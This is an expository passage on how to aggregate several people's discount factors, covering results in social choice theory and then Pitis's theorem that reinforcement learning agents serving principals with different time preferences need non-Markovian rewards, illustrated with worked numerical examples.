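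Suppose Constantine and Patience each found a family, and each period is one generation. Their generation can take 10 units of utility or leave 12 units for the next. Both founders prefer the 10, as they did in their household, but their children prefer the 12. The planner may therefore apply a discount factor of 0.9, value the 12 units at 10.8 and overrule both founders.

By Harsanyi's theorem, a planner who respects intergenerational Pareto maximises a weighted sum of the utilities of everyone in every generation. Feng and Ke also require every weight to be positive. If she gives each founder a weight of one half, the founders' concern for their descendants gives the next three generations weights of 0.65, 0.445 and about 0.319, the same present-biased pattern as the household's. She makes up the difference between these weights and those implied by a constant discount rate by giving later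 generations some weight of their own.

| Generation | From the founders' concern | From the concern of generations in between | Added for the generation itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | – | 0.250 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.140 | 0.225 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.319 | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.729 |

The totals are powers of 0.9, so the planner discounts at a constant rate. Feng and Ke explain that this works because nobody in their model values consumption before her own birth. Each generation is in effect infinitely patient about the step into its own period, which offsets the founders' present bias. In a supplement, they show that their results still hold if people value past consumption, as long as they discount it exponentially.

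The method limits which factors the planner can choose. In the table, she gives the members of family i in generation s a weight of

wᵢ(δ − δᵢ)δˢ⁻¹

where wᵢ is the founder's weight and δ is the group's factor. This is positive only if the group's factor is above the family's own. With a group factor of 0.7, Patience's descendants would need negative weights. Feng and Ke prove that if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others', the group must be more patient than its most patient member. For our pair, the factor must be above 0.8.

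If the two families have the same tastes, the planner can offset a shortfall in one family's weights with the other's, and with a finite number of generations the planner's discount factor only has to be above 0.5. But a low factor leaves Patience with very little influence. With a group factor of 0.7, even if Patience had a weight of 1%, Patience's concern for generation 35 alone would exceed the total weight the planner wants to give that generation. With infinitely many generations, the minimum returns to 0.8.

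In a larger group with a finite horizon, the planner's discount factor must be above that of the least patient person with each kind of taste. If Rush, with a factor of 0.2, shared Patience's tastes and Constantine, with a factor of 0.5, had his own, the planner's factor would have to be above 0.5.

Feng and Ke think their result can justify the near-zero rate in the Stern Review, because a large population probably includes some very patient people. But the theorem sets only a minimum discount factor. For our pair, 0.81 and 0.99 both satisfy it. The minimum also depends on a single person. If one citizen in a million discounts at 0.1% a year and has tastes of her own, the government's rate must be below 0.1%, however impatient everybody else is.

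Some economists, including Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees, would leave people's concern for their descendants out of the planner's sum. Generation 3 in the table gets weight from the founders, from the two generations in between and in its own right. Without the weight that comes from concern for descendants, only the planner's own weights would remain, and she could choose the discount factor directly on ethical grounds.

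The theorem applies to a couple only if Constantine on Tuesday counts as a different person from Constantine on Monday. Feng and Ke offer this interpretation in their supplement. Without it, a planner who made Constantine and Patience wait for the 12 units could not claim to be protecting anyone else.

### Unanimity that survives a swap of discount factors

Suppose Constantine and Patience have different tastes and are thinking of moving to another city. Constantine would enjoy the first period there and dislike the second, while Patience would find the first period hard and like the second.

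| | Now | Next period | Value at own factor | Value at the other's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | +6 | −10 | +1 | −2 |
| Patience | −7 | +10 | +1 | −2 |

Both want to move, but together they lose 1 unit now and gain nothing later, so a planner who adds up their utilities in each period would refuse at any discount factor. They agree only because the person who would lose next period is the one who discounts it heavily.

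Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) propose in *Social discount rate* that the planner should have to follow the members' preference for a plan only if every member would prefer it at every member's discount factor. They call this condition *consensus Pareto* and adapt it from work by Gayer and colleagues on bets, where everyone must expect to gain under everyone's beliefs. If two members want to trade only because their discount factors differ, each would refuse the trade at the other's factor. The trade therefore fails the test, and the planner may reject it.

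Hayashi and Lombardi assume that the group and all its members discount exponentially, that no two members have the same discount factor, and that nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others'. They prove that a group that respects consensus Pareto can use any weighted average of its members' tastes, but its discount factor must be that of one member. Unlike the dictator in Jackson and Yariv's result, who decides everything, that member determines only how patient the group is.

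Averaging the factors fails for the same reason as before. For each member's tastes, the condition gives the planner a set of weights on the different discount factors, and the group factor can be constant only if the factors have zero variance under those weights. For example, when Constantine and Patience have the same tastes, swapping their factors changes nothing, so the planner must accept the household's offer of 41, −130 and 100, but with a factor of 0.65 she rejects it.

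Hayashi and Lombardi then add two requirements. The rule must not depend on who holds which preferences, and small changes in the members' preferences must cause only small changes in the group's. The group must then give everyone's tastes equal weight and always use the discount factor at the same rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. For our pair, this means always 0.5 or always 0.8. If the rule switched between ranks, a slight change in somebody's tastes could make the group's factor jump. The theorem does not determine which rank to use, so the members still have to settle their disagreement about discounting.

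### The case for averaging the factors

Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, start from the same condition, which they call *impartial Pareto*. They add fictitious members who combine one person's tastes with another's patience, and require the planner to follow the members' preference only when all the real and fictitious members agree. If this applies to plans of any length, the group's weight on each period is a weighted average of its members' weights, so the group is present-biased, as Constantine and Patience's household was.

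Billot and Qu get a constant discount factor by applying the condition only to plans that differ in the first two periods and requiring stationarity. The group's discount factor and tastes must then be weighted averages of the members'. The two sets of weights can differ, so a group could trust Patience's judgement about time and still care more about Constantine's welfare. With equal weights on their discount factors, the pair's factor is 0.65.

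If unanimity applies only to choices affecting the first two periods, it constrains only how the planner weighs the next period against the present, and an average of the members' discount factors is a reasonable weight. Stationarity then makes her use the same factor for every later step. As a result, she refuses the offer of 41, −130 and 100, even though every member would accept it. The offer affects three periods, so the members' agreement no longer binds her.

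The result also depends on which two periods she compares. Billot and Qu show that she can use the present and any later period. With equal weights, comparing now with ten periods later means averaging 0.5¹⁰ and 0.8¹⁰, which gives a constant factor of about 0.75 per period. The further away the second period is, the closer the group's factor gets to Patience's 0.8. A group that wants to average its members' patience must first agree on a horizon, and Constantine and Patience would disagree about that too.

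If the condition covers three periods, stationarity again implies a dictator. Billot and Qu therefore relax stationarity so that it applies only from the next period onwards. The pair's discount factor is then 0.65 for the first step and about 0.685 for every later one. The more periods the condition covers, the more present-biased the group becomes.

Billot and Qu do not think that present bias is always bad. In one example, a society can have 1 unit now and lose 100 units ten periods later, or have 1.1 units now and lose 0.4 next period. With a constant discount factor of 0.5, it values the first option at 0.902 and the second at 0.900, so it accepts the distant disaster. If it also multiplies all future utility by 0.8, the values become 0.922 and 0.940, and it avoids the disaster. Billot and Qu take this as support for present bias in environmental policy. But the multiplier makes both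 future losses matter less, and the society avoids the disaster only because the second option gives 0.1 more now. The example therefore does not show that present-biased societies protect the distant future better.

### Keeping several rates in play

A planner can also avoid choosing a single discount factor. *On Multiple Discount Rates* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) treats the choice between rates as a problem of social choice and derives three rules from different sets of conditions. The *utilitarian* rule is the one the household's planner used. The *maxmin* rule judges each stream by its lowest value across the discount rates. The *multi-utilitarian* rule considers a set of possible weightings and judges each stream by the one that gives it the lowest value. For our pair, the planner might consider every weight on Patience between 40% and 60%.

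An earlier draft by Chambers and Echenique includes a more cautious rule, which ranks one stream above another only if the first is worth more at every rate under consideration. Constantine and Patience disagree about whether 10 units now is better than 15 next period, so the rule does not rank these two options. The planner can still use it to discard any plan that is worse than another at every rate.

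The maxmin rule multiplies each discounted sum by 1 − δ, so that a constant stream has the same value at every rate. Either member's value can then be the lowest. Without this step, the planner would copy Constantine's choices between rewards.

| Delay before the choice | 10 units, lowest value | 15 units a period later, lowest value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 (Patience) | 2.40 (Patience) | Wait |
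| 1 period | 1.60 (Patience) | 1.88 (Constantine) | Wait |
| 2 periods | 1.25 (Constantine) | 0.94 (Constantine) | Take the 10 |

Patience spreads her concern thinly over many periods, so she gives early rewards the lowest value in the group, while Constantine gives the lowest value to distant ones. On Monday, the planner therefore plans to take the 10 units on Wednesday, but on Wednesday she decides to wait. This is the opposite of the utilitarian planner's reversal.

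These rules never overrule a unanimous preference between two streams of utility, since a stream that is worth more at every rate also has the higher sum and the higher minimum, but they give up stationarity. Chambers and Echenique's draft keeps a limited form of it for the maxmin rule. If a stream is at least as good as getting θ units in every period, it remains so after the planner adds a period of θ at the start. The condition covers only comparisons with constant streams because an added period can make one of two uneven streams smoother than the other, which may give a planner who likes smooth streams a reason to change her ranking.

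*Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) generalises the maxmin rule by adding a penalty to each discount rate, which is smaller for rates the planner has more confidence in. She values each option at its lowest total of value and penalty across the rates, then picks the option with the highest result. If she respects unanimity among a panel of experts, she considers only the rates they recommend. Planners who follow this rule are also time-inconsistent. In our example, a penalty of 0.5 on Constantine's factor is enough to make her wait at a delay of two periods, but she still plans to take the 10 units at a delay of three.

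### Planners who might change their minds

*Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner, 2020) models planners who disagree about how much the future matters but who each admit that their view may change. Millner proves that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the distant future.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose one planner uses Constantine's discount factor and another uses Patience's, and each thinks she has a 10% chance of switching to the other's view in every period. Each discounts the next period at her present factor and judges what happens from then on by the view she expects to hold then.

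| Step | Planner who starts with 0.5 | Planner who starts with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Now to period 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Period 1 to 2 | 0.530 | 0.770 |
| Period 4 to 5 | 0.641 | 0.741 |
| Period 9 to 10 | 0.724 | 0.735 |
| Long run | 0.734 | 0.734 |

The view a planner expects to hold after many periods hardly depends on the one she started with, so the two planners discount distant steps alike. They still value a distant benefit differently because they discount the early steps differently. The planner who starts with a discount factor of 0.5 values a unit in period 10 at about 0.010, and the other values it at 0.055. If neither had any doubts, the values would be about 0.001 and 0.107, so doubt reduces the ratio between them from about 110 to less than 6.

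This argument suits economists who give opinions about public policy better than it suits people with different tastes. Constantine has no reason to expect that he will wake up more patient. Even planners who doubt themselves do not end up with a single constant discount factor, so they may still revise their plans.

### What each rule means for the pair

| Rule | Group's discount factor | Plan that both living members prefer but the group rejects |
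|---|---|---|
| Feng and Ke | Above 0.8, or above 0.5 with the same tastes and a finite horizon | 10 units now instead of 12 for the next generation (at a factor of 0.9) |
| Hayashi and Lombardi | 0.5 or 0.8 | The move to another city |
| Billot and Qu, two periods | 0.65 with equal weights | The offer of 41, −130 and 100 |
| Chambers and Echenique, utilitarian | 0.65, rising towards 0.8 with delay | None |
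| Chambers and Echenique, maxmin | No single factor | None |
| Millner, with a 10% chance of switching | 0.5 or 0.8 at first, 0.734 in the long run | Does not apply, as each planner judges alone |

The rules that deliver a constant factor all reject something that both members want, unless the group simply copies one of them.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule everyone?

A government could instead impose a common rate on ethical grounds. People who defend such a rate may claim that some rate is correct and those who favour another are mistaken, or that citizens' impatience should not count in public decisions, whether or not a correct rate exists. Neither claim implies the other. Someone could believe that zero is the correct rate and still think that a democratic government should follow its citizens' mistaken views. Someone else could think that no rate is correct, but that people's impatience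 about their own consumption is no guide to how to treat their grandchildren.

Experts do not agree on a correct rate. In a survey by Drupp and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018), the most common recommendation for the rate of pure impatience was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. One of these answers could still be right. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021), a review of the field, treats some of these disagreements as permanent and suggests ways to combine the rival ethical theories. A government that rejected citizens' impatience but had no settled theory to replace it could use such a method.

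A public body may also want a fixed schedule of discount rates because its officials change. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what principle could justify such a schedule when decision-makers' tastes change over time. He answers with a condition called time tradeoff invariance, which lets him separate discounting from changes in utility.

The main objection to an imposed rate is that it is paternalistic. Billot and Qu raise it against Frank Ramsey's proposal to discount later generations hardly at all, which they think neglects individual preferences and violates the spirit of democracy. They also object to a group discount factor higher than every member's, as in Feng and Ke's theorem, because it is hard to see how the members' preferences could produce a planner with that factor. Feng and Ke report that Otto Eckstein, Joe Bain and Stephen Marglin believed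 that a government's decisions should reflect only the preferences of people alive at the time.

In *The Social Discount Rate* (2004), Andrew Caplin and John Leahy defended a planner who is more patient than people alive today. As Feng and Ke summarise the argument, future people will value their own consumption more than today's people value it, so a planner who takes future people's feelings into account will be more patient. Because she is also counting the people whom today's decisions affect, she does not claim to know better than the living what is good for them. Caplin and Leahy, like Farhi and Werning, assumed a single representative person in each generation. Feng and Ke's theorem extends the argument to people who differ in patience.

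Hayashi and Lombardi answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that impatience is not purely a matter of taste. They cite Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan's argument that parents' choices shape their children's patience, and studies that link patience to social and economic status. They think a society should not be bound by a preference that results from disadvantages people did not choose. A critic might answer that beliefs can be wrong but discount rates cannot. Hayashi and Lombardi respond that nobody can prove a subjective probability wrong either, and they accept that the final judgement is ideological.

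Their reply is not enough to defend their rule. Upbringing also shapes people's tastes in food and music, yet the rule averages those tastes as they are. The rule also sets the group's patience equal to that of one living member, whose circumstances shaped her patience as much as anyone else's.

Billot and Qu's main example is a harder case for all these replies. Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. Ana would gain 1.96 units while the child is small and lose 2 once it has grown up, and her discount factor is 0.99. Bob would lose 1.9 at first and gain 18 later, and his discount factor is 0.1. Ana values the plan at −0.02 and Bob at −0.1, so neither wants a child. But a child would give the household an average utility of 0.03 in the first period and 8 in the second, so a planner who averages their tastes recommends having one at any discount factor. If Ana and Bob swapped discount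 factors, both would want a child.

Billot and Qu conclude that the couple's agreement is spurious and that the household should have the child. Most couples would probably think the planner is wrong. Ana and Bob each have a sufficient reason to say no, and the planner overrules them for the sake of their own later utility. Caplin and Leahy's argument could support the planner only if the couple's later selves count as other people. The argument is much stronger for a dam or a climate policy, where the people who bear the later burdens had no part in the agreement.

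## Why can one Markovian reward not serve principals with different discount factors?

Engineers who build an artificial agent for several people face the same conflict as Constantine and Patience's planner, because the standard definition of an agent's task has one reward and one discount factor.

### Rewards that ignore the past

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

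A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. A cleaning robot with a Markovian reward earns as much for mopping a floor it mopped an hour ago as for one it mopped last month, unless the state records how dirty the floor is or when it was last mopped. Every MDP has a best policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent with a Markovian reward gains nothing by remembering the past.

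Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows where the reward hypothesis fails for agents that serve several principals, which may be separate people or one person's competing objectives. Many researchers accept this hypothesis, the idea that maximising a sum of rewards can capture anything we mean by a goal.

### Work and play

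Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day to work or play. Playing earns 0.5 for the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5 a day. Working earns 0.3 for the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9 a day. There is only one state, so today's choice never affects tomorrow's options. The agent adds the two discounted sums with equal weights.

| Plan | Play objective | Work objective | Total |
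|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again. If it replans every day, it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

An agent that expects to replan tomorrow still plays today. It knows that tomorrow's options will be the same whatever it does, so it compares only today's rewards, 0.5 for playing and 0.3 for working. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports that much of the research on such problems looks for equilibria in which each choice depends only on the current state. Here the only such equilibrium is to play forever. The agent can do better if its later choices depend on its earlier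 ones. If a single day of play would cause it to play forever, then working today is worth 3 and playing is worth 1, so it works, but it must remember whether it has ever played.

No Markovian reward leads the agent to the best plan either. With one state, a Markovian reward is one number for working and one for playing. If playing has the higher number, the agent always plays, and if working does, it always works. If the numbers are equal, all plans are equally good. To play exactly once, the agent has to know that it has already played.

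### Four axioms that cannot hold together

Pitis's theorem covers any number of states and actions. The principals and the group rank prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The policy may involve chance and may depend on what has happened since the start. Pitis uses four axioms:

- **Expected utility.** The principals and the group all rank lotteries over prospects by expected utility.
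- **Dynamic consistency.** If the group would rather take an action and then follow policy A than take the same action and then follow policy B, it still prefers A to B after taking the action, and vice versa. This is what economists call time consistency.
- **Pareto indifference.** If every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- **Technical conditions.** The group must have a ranking for any combination of the principals' preferences (unrestricted domain), and a change in any one principal's preferences must be able to change it (sensitivity).

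Pitis chose Pareto indifference over full unanimity because Pareto indifference lets a group give negative weight to a principal's wishes. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group may prefer the one the sociopath likes less.

Expected utility and dynamic consistency together imply the Bellman form, in which the value of a prospect is the reward for the first action plus the value of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor that may vary with the state and action. Expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply Harsanyi's result that the group's value is a weighted sum of the principals' values. Sensitivity ensures that no weight is zero.

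By the theorem, no group ranking satisfies all four axioms if each principal satisfies the first two and there are three different policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

### The proof in two orders

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Suppose Constantine and Patience share a household robot that gives their values equal weight. After today's action, the robot can follow policy A, B or C. The table shows what each policy, and each of two random mixtures of A and B, is worth to them tomorrow.

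| Policy from tomorrow | Constantine | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A or B with equal chances | 0 | 1 |
| A with a 75% chance, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0 |

Today's action is the same under the equal-chance mixture and C, so today's rewards cancel when the group compares them. Tomorrow, the mixture is worth the same as C to Constantine and 1 more than C to Patience. Applying the Bellman form to each principal and then adding gives the mixture an advantage of 0.5 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 today. Adding first gives the group an advantage of 1 tomorrow, which the Bellman form multiplies by the group's own discount factor. The two answers must agree, so the group's factor is 0.8.

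The same calculation with the 75% mixture gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in one order and 0.5 times the group's factor in the other, so the group's factor must be 0.5, which contradicts the earlier value.

In general, if D₁ and D₂ are the amounts by which the principals prefer a mixture to C tomorrow, the two orders give

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the principals' discount factors and γ is the group's. A mixture that makes D₁ zero forces γ to equal γ₂, and one that makes D₂ zero forces it to equal γ₁.

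The proof uses unrestricted domain to guarantee that the principals can disagree about A, B and C in the way required, and that their discount factors can differ. If all the factors are the same, the equation always holds, and the weighted sum of the principals' rewards is a suitable Markovian reward. Pitis asks whether there might be an objectively right time preference that an agent should attribute to everyone, which would remove the conflict, but he leaves the question open.

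The weights must be nonzero to rule out a dictator. If Patience's weight were zero, the robot could use Constantine's discount factor and satisfy the other axioms. Constantine would then be a dictator, as in Jackson and Yariv's theorem.

Two dates are enough for Pitis's proof because the principals may get different rewards from the same action, as members of a group with private consumption do. The problem also arises when principals have identical rewards. The hotel owners Alice and Bob always earn the same amount, but an agent that expands after exactly two years has to count the years.

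Besides the four axioms, Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on what happened before the starting state, so the weights must be the same whatever the agent has done. This assumption corresponds to the time invariance that Millner and Heal identified as a premise of Jackson and Yariv's theorem, and dropping either one has the same effect.

### One extra number per principal

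Pitis proves that all four axioms can hold if the group's ranking may depend on the past. At every step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor. In the example, the agent then makes the following choices.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Weighted reward for playing | Weighted reward for working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
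| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.270 | Work |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |

The agent plays once, then works forever, as it planned on day 0. Its reward for playing halves between day 0 and day 1, although the state and action stay the same, so the reward is no longer Markovian.

Any reward that depends on the past becomes Markovian if the state includes the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows so fast that there are more than a billion after 30 days of working or playing. Pitis instead adds one number per principal to the state. It starts at 1, and at each step the agent multiplies it by the principal's discount factor and divides it by the group's. Multiplying this number by the principal's starting weight gives her current weight. The reward is Markovian in this larger state, so the agent can look for its best policy with ordinary methods.

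If each principal's discount factor is constant, the extra numbers are Millner and Heal's shifting weights, and the agent can calculate them from the number of steps taken instead of storing them. Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the sum of several principals' discounted rewards can always find a best strategy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken. They distinguish their work from Pitis's, which they describe as a study of several discount factors within one agent, but his axioms apply equally to separate people.

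Tracking time is not enough if a principal's discount factor depends on what the agent does. Suppose that Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 in a normal week and 0.4 in a week when the robot leaves the house cold. After ten weeks, his weight depends on how many of them were cold, so the robot has to keep count.

#### What is the group's own discount factor?

The rule for the weights does not determine the group's discount factor, because it requires only that a principal's new weight times the group's factor equal her old weight times her own factor. A higher group factor can therefore always be offset by lower weights. Pitis mentions several ways to choose the factor, and the table shows what three of them give on day 1 of the example.

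| Choice | Group's factor from day 0 to day 1 | Weight on play, day 1 | Weight on work, day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the group's factor to 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Use the highest individual factor | 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Keep the sum of the weights constant | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.29 |

In each row, work has 1.8 times the weight of play, so the agent makes the same choices. The group's factor matters when someone compares prospects that start in different states or after different histories. Pitis considers the choice of factor an ethical question and warns researchers not to accept an answer just because it seems to work.

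### Letting the first day's weights fade

Pitis includes dynamic consistency among his axioms but argues against relying on it over long periods. It makes the first decision-maker's weights decisive forever, and he doubts that people should have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

Treating all dates alike doesn't solve the problem. If an agent considers only policies that depend on the current state and picks the one with the best long-run average value, it will always work in the example. But playing on the first day would raise the first decision-maker's value from 3.00 to 3.20 without lowering any later decision-maker's value, so the agent would miss an improvement.

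Pitis therefore proposes two compromises. In *N-step commitment*, the agent shifts its weights for N steps, then resets them. The first decision-maker loses little from this because she hardly cares about the distant future. Playing once and then working for 30 days is worth about 3.09 to her, even if the agent plays every day after that. But the agent plays again whenever it resets.

In *historical discounting*, the old weights fade gradually. Pitis replaces the update of each principal's number with

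new number = η × (old number × principal's factor / group's factor) + (1 − η) × starting weight

where η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent remembers. If η is 1, the weights shift as before and the first day decides everything. If η is 0, the agent starts afresh every day.

In the example, the agent still plays just once if η is high enough, which means above 0.9 when the group's factor is 0.9. With that factor, the agent plays for at least two days before it starts working if η is between 0.6 and 0.9, and it always plays if η is below 0.6. The group's factor now affects behaviour because it sets the size of the old numbers relative to the fresh starting weights. With an η of 0.65, the agent starts to work on the fourth day if the group's factor is 0.9, but plays forever if the factor is 1.

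Pitis tests the method on a version of the example in which tastes change. Over the first ten days, the agent's weight on play moves to a new objective that has a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards play only if the agent has not played for a while. The table shows the best behaviour for different values of η and its value under the first day's preferences.

| η | Behaviour | Value on the first day |
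|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 days, then play every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.30 or 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |

Without memory, the first decision-maker loses about 18% of the highest possible value. With an η of 0.98, she loses less than 0.1%, and after about seven weeks the agent still adopts the routine that suits the new tastes. Her loss is so small partly because she discounts steeply. Even under the patient work objective, a reward 50 days away has only about 0.5% of the weight of a reward today. Someone who cared more about the distant future would lose more when her influence faded.

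### Other goals that a Markovian reward cannot express

In Pitis's example, each objective has a Markovian reward, and the problem arises only when the agent combines them. Other researchers have found single tasks that no Markovian reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who knows which policies she would accept and looks for a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal.

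A designer cannot always find a Markovian reward that expresses what she wants. Suppose a robot moves around a grid, its state is its position, and the designer wants it to pick any direction and always move that way. No Markovian reward can express this, because the right move depends on which direction the robot picked at the start. In another example, an agent moves between two states with the same two actions, and the designer wants it to use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so it also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal.

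Abel and colleagues also show that Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks even if the designer can choose the discount factor. In small simulated environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they drew random sets of acceptable policies and found that, in nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could express only some of them. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

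One of their examples is less troubling than the others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that its two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but a designer has little reason to care which one the agent follows. The grid and the two-action task do not have this weakness.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when several Markovian rewards share a discount factor, a single Markovian reward can replace them only if the agent ranks policies by a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from a few trivial cases, this excludes an agent that maximises the result for the worst-off principal, gives one objective strict priority, or counts how many objectives reach a target. An agent that helps the worst-off principal, for instance, may have to know what each principal has received so far,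 just as the agent in Pitis's example has to know whether it has played.

When principals have the same discount factor, a weighted sum is the only way to combine their rewards into one Markovian reward, and even a weighted sum does not work when their factors differ.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not merely to make the right one optimal. They chose this test because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. If the reward only has to make the right policy optimal, a Markovian reward can express any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Even under this weaker test, it cannot express the policy of playing once and then working, because that policy depends on the past.

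They find similar limits for two other kinds of goal. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can turn an agent that maximises expected reward into a cautious one that prefers a certain 5 units to a 50% chance of 11. A Markovian reward also cannot express an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" in every environment, because the reward would have to depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

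Keeping several rewards separate may help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a collection of Markovian rewards can characterise any set of acceptable deterministic policies. The agent still needs a rule for trading one reward off against another.

### Weights that follow the principals' predictions

Principals may also disagree about how the world works, though Pitis assumes that they all use the same probabilities. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show that differing beliefs also require weights that shift over time.

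In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either split it or give it all to one of them. Each gets 20 units of utility from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob thinks the opposite. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units. Both prefer this to splitting the cake, which gives each of them 20.

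A robot that always gave Alice and Bob equal weight would split the cake. To carry out the bet, the robot must instead multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot observes. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight rises to 90% and Bob's falls to 10%, so Alice gets the cake. Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-efficient, judged by each principal's own beliefs at the start, only if it updates the weights this way. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

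In another test, an agent acted for two principals in a simulated grid world. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first principal's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1/0.8, so the ratio had grown about sixfold after eight moves. The agent then turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first failure reduced the first principal's weight to zero.

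These weights depend on what the agent observes, so they cannot be computed from elapsed time alone. If principals differ in both beliefs and patience, each one's weight is multiplied at every step by her discount factor and by the probability she gave to the latest observation, so the agent still needs to track only one number per principal.

Critch had proposed the idea a year earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) for higher-stakes cases, such as two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on how the system will treat them, they may build competing ones. But such an agreement lasts only while the parties are willing to keep it, and Desai and colleagues note that a principal who is losing the bet may want to stop cooperating.

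Pitis objects that such bets are wasteful if the agent knows more than its principals. Suppose the robot knows that the cake will look red 90% of the time. The bet then gives Alice a true expected utility of 27 and Bob 3, for a total of 30, while always splitting the cake gives a total of 40. He concludes that people should try to agree on the probabilities first. This is the same worry Mongin raised about spurious unanimity.

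### How far this applies to language models

Pitis extends his results to agents, such as language models, that choose at random but are more likely to choose better options. He argues that, for practical purposes, the impossibility applies to these agents whenever someone combines objectives that may have different time preferences.

The theorem creates a difficulty only when the principals' discount factors differ. If a developer scores each complete answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and adds the two scores, no principal is comparing rewards at different times. If the developer spreads the rewards over several steps but discounts them all at the same rate, or not at all, the factors are equal and a weighted sum can be a Markovian reward. Even then, Skalse and Abate's limits on other ways to combine objectives still apply.

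Pitis notes that researchers sometimes use discounting to make learning easier, so a discount factor in a training algorithm does not always describe someone's patience. Two reward signals with different factors chosen for this purpose do not represent two principals who disagree about the future, so the axioms give no reason to respect both factors.

The result matters more for an agent that works for several people over weeks or months. One user may want a program finished today, while another will have to maintain it for years. An agent can apply the shifting weights if it records how long it has been working, but its designers would still have to find out how patient each user is, choose the starting weights, and decide how long those weights should bind people who join later.

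Many developers estimate the reward from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. Skalse and Abate point out that most methods for doing this assume one Markovian reward explains the choices. That assumption can be wrong if the choices come from people with different discount factors, or from one person who weighs work against play, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct it.

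## How is the best policy for several discount factors computed?

The committed planner's problem is to find the policy for an MDP that maximizes the sum of all principals' discounted rewards, counted from the first step, when each principal has its own reward and discount factor. Solving it does not settle whether later decisions should still use the weights from the first step. Operations researchers worked out the main solution in the 1990s.

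### Why the best policy settles down

*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, a 1994 paper by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz, studies sums of discounted rewards with different discount factors. Such sums arise even with a single owner. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz give the example of a company that discounts money at the interest rate while the price of a component falls exponentially at its own rate. If interest is 5% a year and the component gets 20% cheaper every year, the company's annual discount factor is about 0.95 for revenue and 0.76 for spending on the component.

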